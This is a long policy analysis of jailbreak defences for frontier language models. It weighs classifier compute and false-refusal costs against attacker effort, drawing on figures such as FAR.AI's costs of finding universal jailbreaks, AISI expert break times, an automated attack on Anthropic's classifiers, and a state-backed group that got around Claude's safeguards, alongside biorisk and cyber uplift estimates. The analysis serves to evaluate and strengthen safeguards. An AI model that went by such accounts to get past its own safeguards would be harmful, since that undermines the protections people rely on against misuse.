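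Measures of cost vary just as widely. Anthropic counts refusals in ordinary traffic, where few requests are borderline. Luo and Han test for false refusals with 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, and their three recommended combinations refused between 1.2% and 8.0% of them. Because the prompts differ so much, comparing these refusal rates with Anthropic's doesn't show which defence is stricter. Converting seconds of delay or billions of parameters into Anthropic's relative compute would also require knowing the hardware and the traffic.

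A combined chart could be misleading, as the conflicting results for Prompt Guard show. In the 2026 *SoK* survey, it refused every harmless request, which put it among the dominated defences. But Luo and Han found that it barely affected usefulness, and it had the best overall score of any guard in the 2025 guard survey. Differences in version, threshold or test prompts might explain the conflict. Until the cause is known, developers should not adopt or reject Prompt Guard based on any one of these results.

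### What the averages hide

An average refusal rate of 0.05% can still mean frequent refusals for a small group of users. If refusals were spread evenly, someone who made 20 requests a day would get one about every 100 days. But suppose that scientists working on sensitive topics make 0.5% of all requests and receive all the refusals. The classifiers would then refuse 10% of their requests, or two a day for a scientist who makes 20.

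Anthropic's papers suggest that refusals are concentrated in this way. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false refusals on questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The new system uses so little compute because of the probe, so the saving may come with more false refusals for scientists, although the second check corrects some of the probe's mistakes.

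Security engineers, whose requests resemble an attacker's, may be worse off. Both papers tested classifiers for requests about weapons, not hacking, so their refusal rates are weak evidence about this group. Those rates also don't apply to every later Claude model, because Anthropic chose a much larger safety margin for Fable 5.

A developer that looks only at the average refusal rate might not notice how much a defence burdens specialists. To measure that burden, it would have to report refusals separately for working biologists, chemists and security engineers. It could then reduce the burden through trusted access, without weakening the classifiers for everyone else.

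### Who does the measuring

Most of the evidence for the best classifiers comes from Anthropic, which sells the model. Anthropic wrote the constitution, chose the questions, graded the answers and counted refusals in traffic that nobody else can see. Government institutes in the UK and the US and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the new system, but the published comparison relies on Anthropic's bounty programme. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, but its reviewers could not rerun the tests on Claude's user traffic.

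Independent researchers have difficulty testing defences on the strongest commercial models. Luo and Han mostly avoided these models because their attacks almost never worked on them in pilot tests, so they could not have shown that an extra defence helped. Testing such models is also expensive, and a company may tighten the safeguards on an account that keeps sending attacks. Most of what outsiders know about guards therefore comes from weaker models, and they know less than developers do about the systems that could do the greatest harm.

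### When attackers adapt

A defence that is on the frontier when tested can also become dominated later. The open guards in the 2025 guard survey did reasonably well on average. But one attack, which unfolded over several messages and adapted to the model's replies, succeeded 91% of the time with no guard, 92% with GuardReasoner on inputs and 96% with WildGuard on inputs. Against this attack, running no guard dominates both, since they add cost without lowering the success rate.

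A developer that judges defences only by their average performance can discard one that helps against an adaptive attack. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt, had the worst average in the survey and let through more attacks than an unguarded model. But against the adaptive attack, only SmoothLLM and GradientCuff did better than no guard. SmoothLLM reduced the attack's success rate to 85%, while GradientCuff reduced it to 64% but was much slower.

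Anthropic's first classifiers also became less effective over time. They beat every alternative in the 2025 comparison, but within a year attackers had found two families of techniques that got past them. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that automated tests are not enough and that developers must keep paying people to attack their systems. Anthropic paid $95,000 in rewards for the first bounty programme and $55,000 for the public demo, not counting the salaries of the researchers who studied the results. The 1% overhead covers running the new classifiers, but not finding new weaknesses in them or retraining them.

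## How much harder defences make an attack

Most tests of jailbreak defences measure how often attacks succeed. To decide whether a defence is worth its cost, a developer also needs to know how much an attacker would have to spend to beat it.

### Why success rates mislead

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should measure the attacker's effort. It gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One agrees at once, while the other refuses nine times and agrees on the tenth attempt. In a test that allows ten attempts, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much work to break. Computer security specialists already measure this effort for other systems and call it the "work factor".

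The rules of a test can also change which model looks safest. Cisco attacked 15 commercial models with single messages, and then with conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the attack success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Single-message attacks succeeded relatively often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, but conversational attacks on it succeeded only about 8% of the time, the lowest rate of any model tested.

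An attack requires at least four resources: money for queries and accounts, compute, time, and skill. Attackers can often substitute one for another. For example, an expert might find a jailbreak in an afternoon, while a novice with the right software might need thousands of automated attempts.

Finding a jailbreak also takes far more effort than using one that somebody else has found. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) measures attacks by the compute they use, and notes that looking up a ready-made jailbreak would count as using no compute. It argues that such jailbreaks have limited value because developers are likely to block them in newer models. In a draft framework for rating jailbreaks used in cyberattacks, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, gives each jailbreak one score for how easily people can discover it and another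 for how easily they can deploy it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

Researchers have not agreed on how to combine the compute, money and expert time an attack takes into one figure. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is not even an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. The best evidence therefore comes from separate studies of each.

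### Measuring an attack in compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs to run a model. They count the operations used by the target model, any second model that helps write the attack, and the judge that checks the answers.

They then draw a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average compute an attacker has used on each harmful request, and the vertical axis shows the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded by that point. A steep curve means the model takes little compute to break. To compare curves, the researchers use the average compute at which the success rate first reaches 50%.

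They also divide the area under each curve by the total compute to get the attack's average efficiency. This helps compare attacks when none reaches 50%. For example, two attacks on one version of the model Tulu 3 both fell short of 50%, but one was seven times as efficient as the other.

The main experiment used 200 harmful requests, with up to ten attempts at each. The researchers tried ready-made templates, a second model that rewrites failed attempts, and a mathematical optimisation that needs access to the target's weights. The table shows some results for the templates and the optimisation, with compute in trillions of operations.

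| Model | Compute to reach 50%, optimisation | Compute to reach 50%, templates | Template success within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 13 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 23 | 94% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Never reached 50% | 21 | 86% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189 | 25 | 83% |

The templates succeed almost equally often against all three Qwen2.5 models, but the largest takes nearly three times as much compute to break as the smallest. With optimisation, it takes 20 times as much.

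However, the factor of 20 makes the larger model look better defended than it is. That model is about 15 times the size of the smallest, so each step of the attack needs about 15 times as much compute. This accounts for most of the increase, and little of it comes from the attacker needing more steps.

Qwen3's extra safety training slightly increased the compute needed for the template attacks but greatly reduced it for the optimisation attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues think this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text that optimisation produces. The benefit also varied by subject. Breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much compute for harassment as for cybercrime, and the templates were more efficient on cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons than before the training.

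Later training can also undo earlier gains. After Tulu 3 learned from example answers, the templates needed 52 trillion operations to reach 50%. This fell to 41 trillion after the developers trained the model on people's preferences between answers, and to 26 trillion after a final stage of reinforcement learning. A developer that tests its model partway through training may therefore overestimate how robust the finished model will be.

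All of these attacks are very cheap. The optimisation attack took at most about ten hours on one graphics chip for all 200 requests, or three minutes each. If the chip costs $1 an hour to rent, that is five cents per request. None of the differences the experiment measured would put off a serious attacker. The experiment is useful for comparing training methods, but it covered only small open models, without the classifiers that surround commercial ones.

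### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

In July 2026, FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of jailbreaking four commercial models. Its researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and built software to combine them. According to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks. A jailbreak counted as universal if it passed the 75% mark in at least one of these areas.

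| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attempts | From 500 expert-guided attempts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The most robust models therefore cost at least 245 times as much to break by this method as the least robust. Breaking a model in just one area sometimes cost even less. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 for cyberattacks alone at $24.

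The full *AI Security Leaderboard* report explains that $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, because FAR.AI never broke those two models. If 1,000 random attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or one in 333. Finding a universal jailbreak might then take only a few hundred more attempts, or it might take millions, or none of the combinations might work.

About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert-guided ones. If every attempt costs the same, an expert would need to spend only about $5 on queries, and the expert's time would be the main cost. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same calculation gives about $11.

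FAR.AI describes its dollar figures as a measure of how hard a jailbreak is to find, not the price one would fetch on a market. It assumes that the attacker already has its software, so the figures leave out the cost of building it. They also leave out the risk of a ban, which could make a $58 search much harder to finish. On the other hand, some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and code repositories, where FAR.AI estimates that anyone could find them in about 15 minutes. FAR.AI also held some attacks back from the test.

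FAR.AI also published a minimum standard consisting of attacks that at least some developers already know how to stop. It argues that the weaker companies could close most of the gap without a scientific breakthrough. If so, the next dollar spent on robustness would probably achieve more at xAI or Google than at Anthropic or OpenAI, since an attacker who fails with one model can try another.

### When the defender pays once and attackers pay each time

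Adversarial training is one way to make a model harder to attack. Researchers attack the model, add the attacks to its training data, retrain it and repeat. In an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI described early results from small models. He reported that doubling the compute used for adversarial training doubled the compute an attacker needed, but the defender had to use orders of magnitude more compute than the attacker.

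The full study turned out slightly worse for defenders. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, found that the attacker's cost rises less than proportionally. The relationship is roughly:

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

Here *A* is the compute an attacker needs for a given success rate, *D* is the compute the defender uses for adversarial training, and *k* and *s* are constants that depend on the model and task. In the study, *s* was below 1 for every model size. If it were 0.8, doubling *D* would raise *A* by 74%, and multiplying *D* by 100 would multiply *A* by about 40. If both sides doubled their compute, attacks would succeed more often.

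In one of the experiments, adversarial training used 0.001% as much compute as the original training, and attacking a single example took roughly 10 to 100 times less compute than the adversarial training. If a developer spent $100 million on compute to train a model, adversarial training at that ratio would cost $1,000, and an attacker would pay roughly $10 to $100 for each harmful request.

But the developer pays only once for each model. If 1,000 attackers each want answers to 20 requests and need a separate attack for each request, they will spend $200,000 in total, 200 times as much as the developer. If the developer then spends another $1,000 to double its adversarial training, and *s* is 0.8, the attackers will have to spend another $148,000. The ratio of 100 to one is therefore no reason to give up on adversarial training.

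Deterring individual attackers matters more. In this example, doubling the training raises each attacker's cost from $200 to about $350, which would not deter someone planning a serious crime. If the trend continued far enough, the developer could raise that cost to $20,000 by spending about $316,000. That would still be cheap for a company with a $100 million model, provided the training did not make the model refuse too many harmless requests.

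The result changes if attackers share what they find. If the first attacker spends $200 on a universal jailbreak and posts it online, the other 999 can use it almost for free, and the developer has spent five times as much as all 1,000 attackers combined. Even if a jailbreak costs $14,200 to find, 100 people who split the cost before the developer blocks it pay only $142 each. How quickly the developer finds and blocks shared jailbreaks may therefore matter more than how much it spends on training.

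These figures are only illustrative. Howe and colleagues mostly tested small models that sort text into two categories, such as spam and genuine email, and their strongest attack needed access to the model's weights. An attacker who can only send messages to a commercial model would probably need more computing power. The researchers also found that attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. If this trend continued, sufficiently large models with adversarial training might eventually take more computing power to attack than to defend, although nobody has shown this for the models that companies sell.

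### What has made models harder to break

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its own experts take to break a system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. The experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak that made the first system answer requests about biological misuse. They needed more than seven hours to break the second, and had to invent a new jailbreak.

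This fortyfold increase is encouraging, but it comes from only two systems, and the first was quick to break partly because someone had already published a working jailbreak. Davies, whose team does this testing, calls time "a pretty rough metric". The time needed also depends on the attacker's skill, and AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

AISI found little sign that models become robust simply by becoming smarter. Some researchers had hoped they would, because a smarter model might recognise what an attacker was doing. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in the scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (*R*² = 0.097). In one of Howe and colleagues' tests without adversarial training, a model was easier to attack than one more than 50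 times smaller.

AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort developers put into building and testing safeguards. The best evidence is Davies's report that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. The model was equally intelligent in both cases, so the difference most likely came from the extra protection its developer had given to biology. Effort also varies between companies. Among the latest models Davies's team had tested, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

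A model's ability to reason may still help. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast roughly halved the 88% success rate of attacks spread over a conversation. But developers also train models specifically to resist attacks, and it can be hard to separate the effect of that training from the effect of reasoning. OpenAI, assessing its own models, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol and attributes this partly to new safety training.

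By its December 2025 report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. These jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, from February 2026, describes an automated attack on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers that cost only about $330 but took 660,000 queries from accounts exempt from bans, so account monitoring is an important part of the defence. According to the same post, AISI had still broken every model it had tested.

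Those are the latest overall figures from AISI. The comparison of expert times covers models released up to October 2025, and AISI's list of posts shows no second edition of the report as of late October 2026. Newer evidence suggests that persistent attacks still work. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026. Its results show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

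AISI's perfect record is compatible with FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because FAR.AI combined techniques that were already public, while AISI's specialists can spend hours or months inventing new ones. The results suggest that the best safeguards now stop people who rely on known methods but not the most skilled attackers.

### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may also make the model's answers worse. This makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to make more attempts and do more checking. Zhu and colleagues found that the loss of capability is much larger for weak models than for strong ones. The most effective attack they tested reduced the performance of Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, by only about 2%.

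Weaker models often failed because they could not understand a disguised request. Stronger models could understand the request and still answer it well. On all five of the study's biology tests, Opus 4.6 did better after an average jailbreak than Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did without one.

The averages include many jailbreaks that would fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. Among those that often got past the classifiers, some of the most complicated reduced the model's performance by about a third. A classifier that fails to stop an attacker can therefore still worsen their results by forcing them to use a more complicated jailbreak. But the most effective attack got past the classifiers with almost no loss in performance, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such losses when arguing that a model is safe.

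Jailbreaks reduced performance more on tasks that required more reasoning. Across all the models, the average loss was 12.0% on the test that needed the least reasoning and 21.8% on the one that needed the most. In a preliminary experiment, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 by 40% when it worked as an agent.

This last result suggests that jailbreaks may still be a real handicap in long tasks, although it comes from a single early test. The main results are also limited because the researchers tested only Claude models and used harmless multiple-choice questions in place of dangerous ones. They tried ten ways of asking each question and reported the best result, so a less careful attacker would probably lose more performance.

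The loss in performance caused by a jailbreak matters less when the attacker can recognise a good answer. Someone trying to break into a computer usually knows whether an attempt has worked. If a jailbreak makes each attempt 40% less likely to succeed, they will need about 1.7 times as many attempts on average, while a 2% loss would make almost no difference. But a novice following instructions for a biological experiment may not discover a mistake until the experiment fails.

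## How much harm a stronger defence prevents

The benefit of a stronger defence depends on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, and on how many attackers would switch to another model. Making a model harder to jailbreak prevents no harm if the attacker would have failed even with its help, or would have done just as well with a different model.

### What novices gain in a laboratory

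The best evidence on biology comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could search the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what an attacker could get from a very good jailbreak.

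Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This looks like no uplift, but the result is very uncertain because so few people succeeded. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut novices' chances by about three-quarters or more than doubled them. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

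Other results slightly favoured people with models. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

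Models help much more with questions on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. On one such test, about fixing failed virology experiments, leading experts averaged 22%, novices with models 28%, and the latest models on their own 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Novices apparently fail to use much of what a model could tell them.

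The models may have helped so little in the laboratory partly because text is a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and a smarter chatbot would not necessarily change that. But the models also made mistakes. Joe Torres, one of the researchers, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, later analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent bad advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, so the trial is weak reassurance about a model released in 2026.

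Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records what a repeat would find. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same people had forecast 27% for the original trial, so they may have overcorrected.

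Developers also test biological uplift, mostly by grading written plans. In a trial described in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with a model's help and 0.37 with only the internet. Even their best plans had flaws that would probably have stopped them working. But experts start much closer to success than novices and are better at spotting wrong answers, so a modest improvement in an expert's chances could add more risk than a large improvement in a novice's.

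### What hackers gain

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so a hacker's manual skills matter less. AISI tests this on simulated company networks. The main simulation in its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI says Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing. But the simulated networks have no staff trying to stop the attack, so success on them does not guarantee success against a well-defended company.

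Criminals and spies have also used models in real attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had got around Claude's safeguards and used the model to attack about 30 organisations, breaking into a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work. This is good evidence that skilled attackers find a jailbroken model useful, but it does not measure uplift, because nobody knows how many of these organisations the group would have broken into without Claude.

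Attackers may not need a jailbreak if they can use an open model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested whether GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could use public security fixes for the Firefox browser to develop attacks before the fixes reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. The uplift to attackers is large, but no safeguard at Anthropic or OpenAI could have prevented it.

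### How far behind the alternatives are

Several groups have estimated how many months the best open models lag behind the best closed ones.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| AISI, on models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
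| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

The general lag has grown slightly, while AISI found that the cyber lag had shrunk. Both results can be true because the tests cover different skills. None of the figures is specifically about biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other subjects.

An open model that lags closed models by only a few months can still be much less capable. In May 2026 Epoch AI put the general gap at eight points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag also depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched four-month-old closed models on AISI's short cyber tasks, but on the long simulated attack it only matched one that was almost seven months old. CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.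 The two institutes then tested Kimi K3, a newer open model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the American leaders by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not block the attacks the testers asked for.

Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, AISI's longest runs cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who doesn't need the best model has a reason to use a weaker, cheaper one, even if the best model has no safeguards.

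An attacker who fails against Claude or GPT can also try a less protected commercial model instead of an open one. FAR.AI's leaderboard lists universal jailbreaks for some commercial models that cost under $300.

No study has measured what share of attackers blocked by one model would get help elsewhere. The share probably varies enormously with what they want to do. Almost everyone who wants help writing a fraudulent email could get it from an older open model, so stronger safeguards on a frontier model would prevent very little fraud of that kind. If only one company's newest model can find a certain kind of software flaw, attackers who need that ability can't get it elsewhere.

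Switching to another model may also reduce an attacker's chances of success. Suppose 20% of attackers give up and the other 80% switch to a weaker model, which makes them half as likely to succeed. The defence then prevents 60% of the harm, rather than the 20% it would prevent if the other model were just as good.

### Why a short lead can still be valuable

Suppose a developer releases a model with a dangerous new ability, and an open model matches it six months later. For those six months, the developer's safeguards are the main thing keeping the ability from attackers. After that, attackers can download the open model, and a patient attacker might wait for it. If the developer runs the same classifier for a year, it pays for 12 months but gets most of the benefit in the first six.

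Robustness is therefore worth most on the newest and most capable models. Once open models catch up with an older one, the developer could reasonably relax its safeguards and spend the savings elsewhere. It would first need to check that the open models had caught up on the dangerous skill, since models with similar average scores could still differ widely in virology or hacking. Robustness would remain useful on later models, because each new frontier model may bring new dangers and put the developer ahead of open models again.

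Delaying attackers is useful even if they will get the same capabilities without safeguards in six months. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time", when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses first.

Suppose a freely available capability creates a 40-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and defenders need a year of work to make it harmless. If robust safeguards keep the capability from attackers for the first four months of that work, society is exposed for eight months instead of 12, and the total chance of catastrophe falls from 40 to about 27 in 10,000. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the delay prevents about $1.3 billion in expected losses.

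Defenders have to use the time, though, and some are trying to. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of government money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The US has introduced new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Checks on DNA orders are especially useful because they can stop attackers regardless of which model the attackers used.

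In cybersecurity, defenders may be too slow to benefit fully from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, who argues that open models help defenders too. His company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Papadatos, a critic in the same article, thinks this argument is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment supports Papadatos, since the attacks worked because users had not yet received a fix that defenders had already written.

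### A break-even rule

A developer can combine these considerations in a simple rule. A defence is worth its cost if:

Δ*p* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the defence would lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe if attackers had no other model to use, and *s* is the share of attackers who would go elsewhere and do just as much harm. *L* is the loss from a catastrophe, and *C* is the yearly cost of the defence.

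Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on running its models, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A defence with a 1% compute overhead, about the same as Anthropic's newer classifiers, costs $100 million a year. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. A defence with a 23.7% overhead, the same as Anthropic's first classifiers, costs $2.37 billion a year and must lower that probability by about 24 in 10,000 to break even.

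False refusals also have a cost. If each request costs one cent to run, $10 billion pays for a trillion requests a year. Suppose the cheaper defence wrongly refuses 0.05% of them and the more expensive one 0.38%, close to the rates Anthropic reported. If each false refusal costs $1 in lost goodwill, false refusals add $500 million to the cost of the first defence and $3.8 billion to the cost of the second.

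| Compute overhead | Costs included | Yearly cost | Fall needed if nobody goes elsewhere | Fall needed if 80% go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Compute only | $0.1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 |
| 1% | Compute and false refusals | $0.6 billion | 6 in 10,000 | 30 in 10,000 |
| 23.7% | Compute only | $2.37 billion | 24 in 10,000 | 119 in 10,000 |
| 23.7% | Compute and false refusals | $6.17 billion | 62 in 10,000 | 309 in 10,000 |

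For the cheaper defence, false refusals cost five times as much as compute, and they would still cost more at 25 cents each. A developer that has already cut its compute overhead to 1% should therefore focus more on reducing false refusals than on saving more compute.

If 80% of attackers would go elsewhere when blocked, a defence has to block five times as many attacks to be worth its cost as it would if none did. At 95%, it has to block 20 times as many. So it makes little sense to spend heavily on blocking something that a free model already does well.

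Developers should judge an improvement to an existing defence by the additional harm it would prevent. Classifiers that use 1% of a developer's compute may stop most amateurs, while using another 1% may only slow down a few experts who would still get through.

### Whether the necessary fall is plausible

Forecasts of biological risk give a rough idea of how large Δ*p* could be. After learning the result of the laboratory trial, the people Parry and colleagues surveyed gave a median chance of 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000, that humans would cause a major outbreak in 2028. A major outbreak was one that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. These thresholds are equal if each death is valued at $10 million.

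On that forecast, the more expensive defence cannot pay for itself by preventing outbreaks, because it would have to remove more risk than exists. The cheaper one would have to remove 30% of the risk, even if no attackers went elsewhere. That would be difficult, because the forecast includes laboratory accidents and attacks by people who never use a language model, which the defence cannot prevent. If 80% of attackers went elsewhere, the cheaper defence could not pay for itself either.

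The answer changes if models give much more uplift. The same forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 40 in 10,000. To be worth its cost, the cheaper defence would have to prevent 15% of that increase if nobody went elsewhere, or 75% if 80% did.

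*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a larger effect. Its median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on the troubleshooting test. By May 2026 the latest models had roughly reached that score. Given this increase of 120 in 10,000, the cheaper defence would have to prevent only 5% of the added risk to be worth its cost, or 25% if most attackers went elsewhere. The more expensive defence would have to prevent about half of the added risk even if no attackers went elsewhere.

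These forecasts are educated guesses, and the score on the troubleshooting test was only one of the conditions the experts considered. The laboratory trial also gives a reason to doubt that high test scores predict successful attacks. Still, the forecasts suggest that a cheap defence on a frontier model is a reasonable purchase if uplift is growing, and that an expensive one is reasonable only if uplift is very high or the loss is much larger.

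The loss could be much larger, since $1 trillion is the minimum for the outbreaks in the first survey. At the same value per death, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would cause a loss of $100 trillion. Every figure in the last two columns of the table would then be 100 times smaller, and the more expensive defence would need to lower the yearly probability by less than 1 in 10,000 if nobody went elsewhere.

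The probability of catastrophe and the size of the loss therefore matter more than the cost of the defence. The full costs of the two defences in the table differ by a factor of about ten, and a developer can measure most of them. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the forecasts for outbreak risk ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Assuming a $1 trillion loss, even the cheaper defence would not recover its compute costs at the bottom of that range, but at the top it would recover them by removing 1% of the risk. Better measurements of classifier overhead will not settle this disagreement about risk, but another laboratory trial with current models might narrow it.

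Cybercrime is easier to assess because it causes smaller losses more often, so a developer can estimate yearly damage instead of the probability and size of a single loss. If jailbroken models added $5 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, a defence that blocked 10% of that harm would prevent $500 million. If 80% of the blocked criminals did the same damage with other models, the benefit would shrink to $100 million, just enough to cover a 1% overhead before counting false refusals.

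### Why companies and society would choose differently

The break-even rule includes everyone's losses, but a developer mostly considers its own. If a jailbreak led to a $1 trillion catastrophe, the developer could face lawsuits, lose customers and perhaps go out of business, but it could not lose more than it was worth. It might also be hard to prove in court that the catastrophe would not have happened without the model. Suppose the developer expects to bear $20 billion of the loss, or 2%. On compute costs alone, the cheaper defence would then have to lower the probability of catastrophe by 50 in 10,000, rather than 1 in 10,000, to be worthwhile for the developer. Stricter liability would bring the developer's calculation closer to society's, but only up to the amount it could pay.

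A developer that responds mainly to bad publicity will spend too much on preventing embarrassing answers and too little on preventing rare disasters. An obscene answer, for example, may embarrass the developer for a week but hurt almost nobody.

A company also benefits when attackers go elsewhere, even if society does not. If an attacker gives up on the company's model and causes the same disaster with a competitor's, the competitor faces the lawsuits and bad publicity. If 80% of attackers switch to another model, society gets only 20% of the benefit it would get if they all gave up. The company in the example avoids its 2% of the loss whether attackers give up or switch, so it still undervalues the defence by a factor of ten. But if 99% switched, society would get only 1% of the benefit, and the company would value the defence at twice its value to society.

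Competition also makes a company lose more from a false refusal than society does. When a refusal drives away a customer who pays $20 a month, the company loses $20 a month. If the customer is just as happy with a competitor, the only loss to society is the inconvenience of switching. But the competitor may have weaker safeguards, and the risk of losing customers gives every company a reason to refuse less than the others do.

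A common standard could solve part of this problem. Suppose two companies offer equally dangerous models and no open model comes close. If only one improves its safeguards, attackers move to the other and society gains almost nothing. Requiring the same defence from both could be well worth it, even if it would be a waste of money for one company alone, because attackers would have no comparable model with weaker safeguards to switch to. Neither company would lose customers for being stricter than its competitor.

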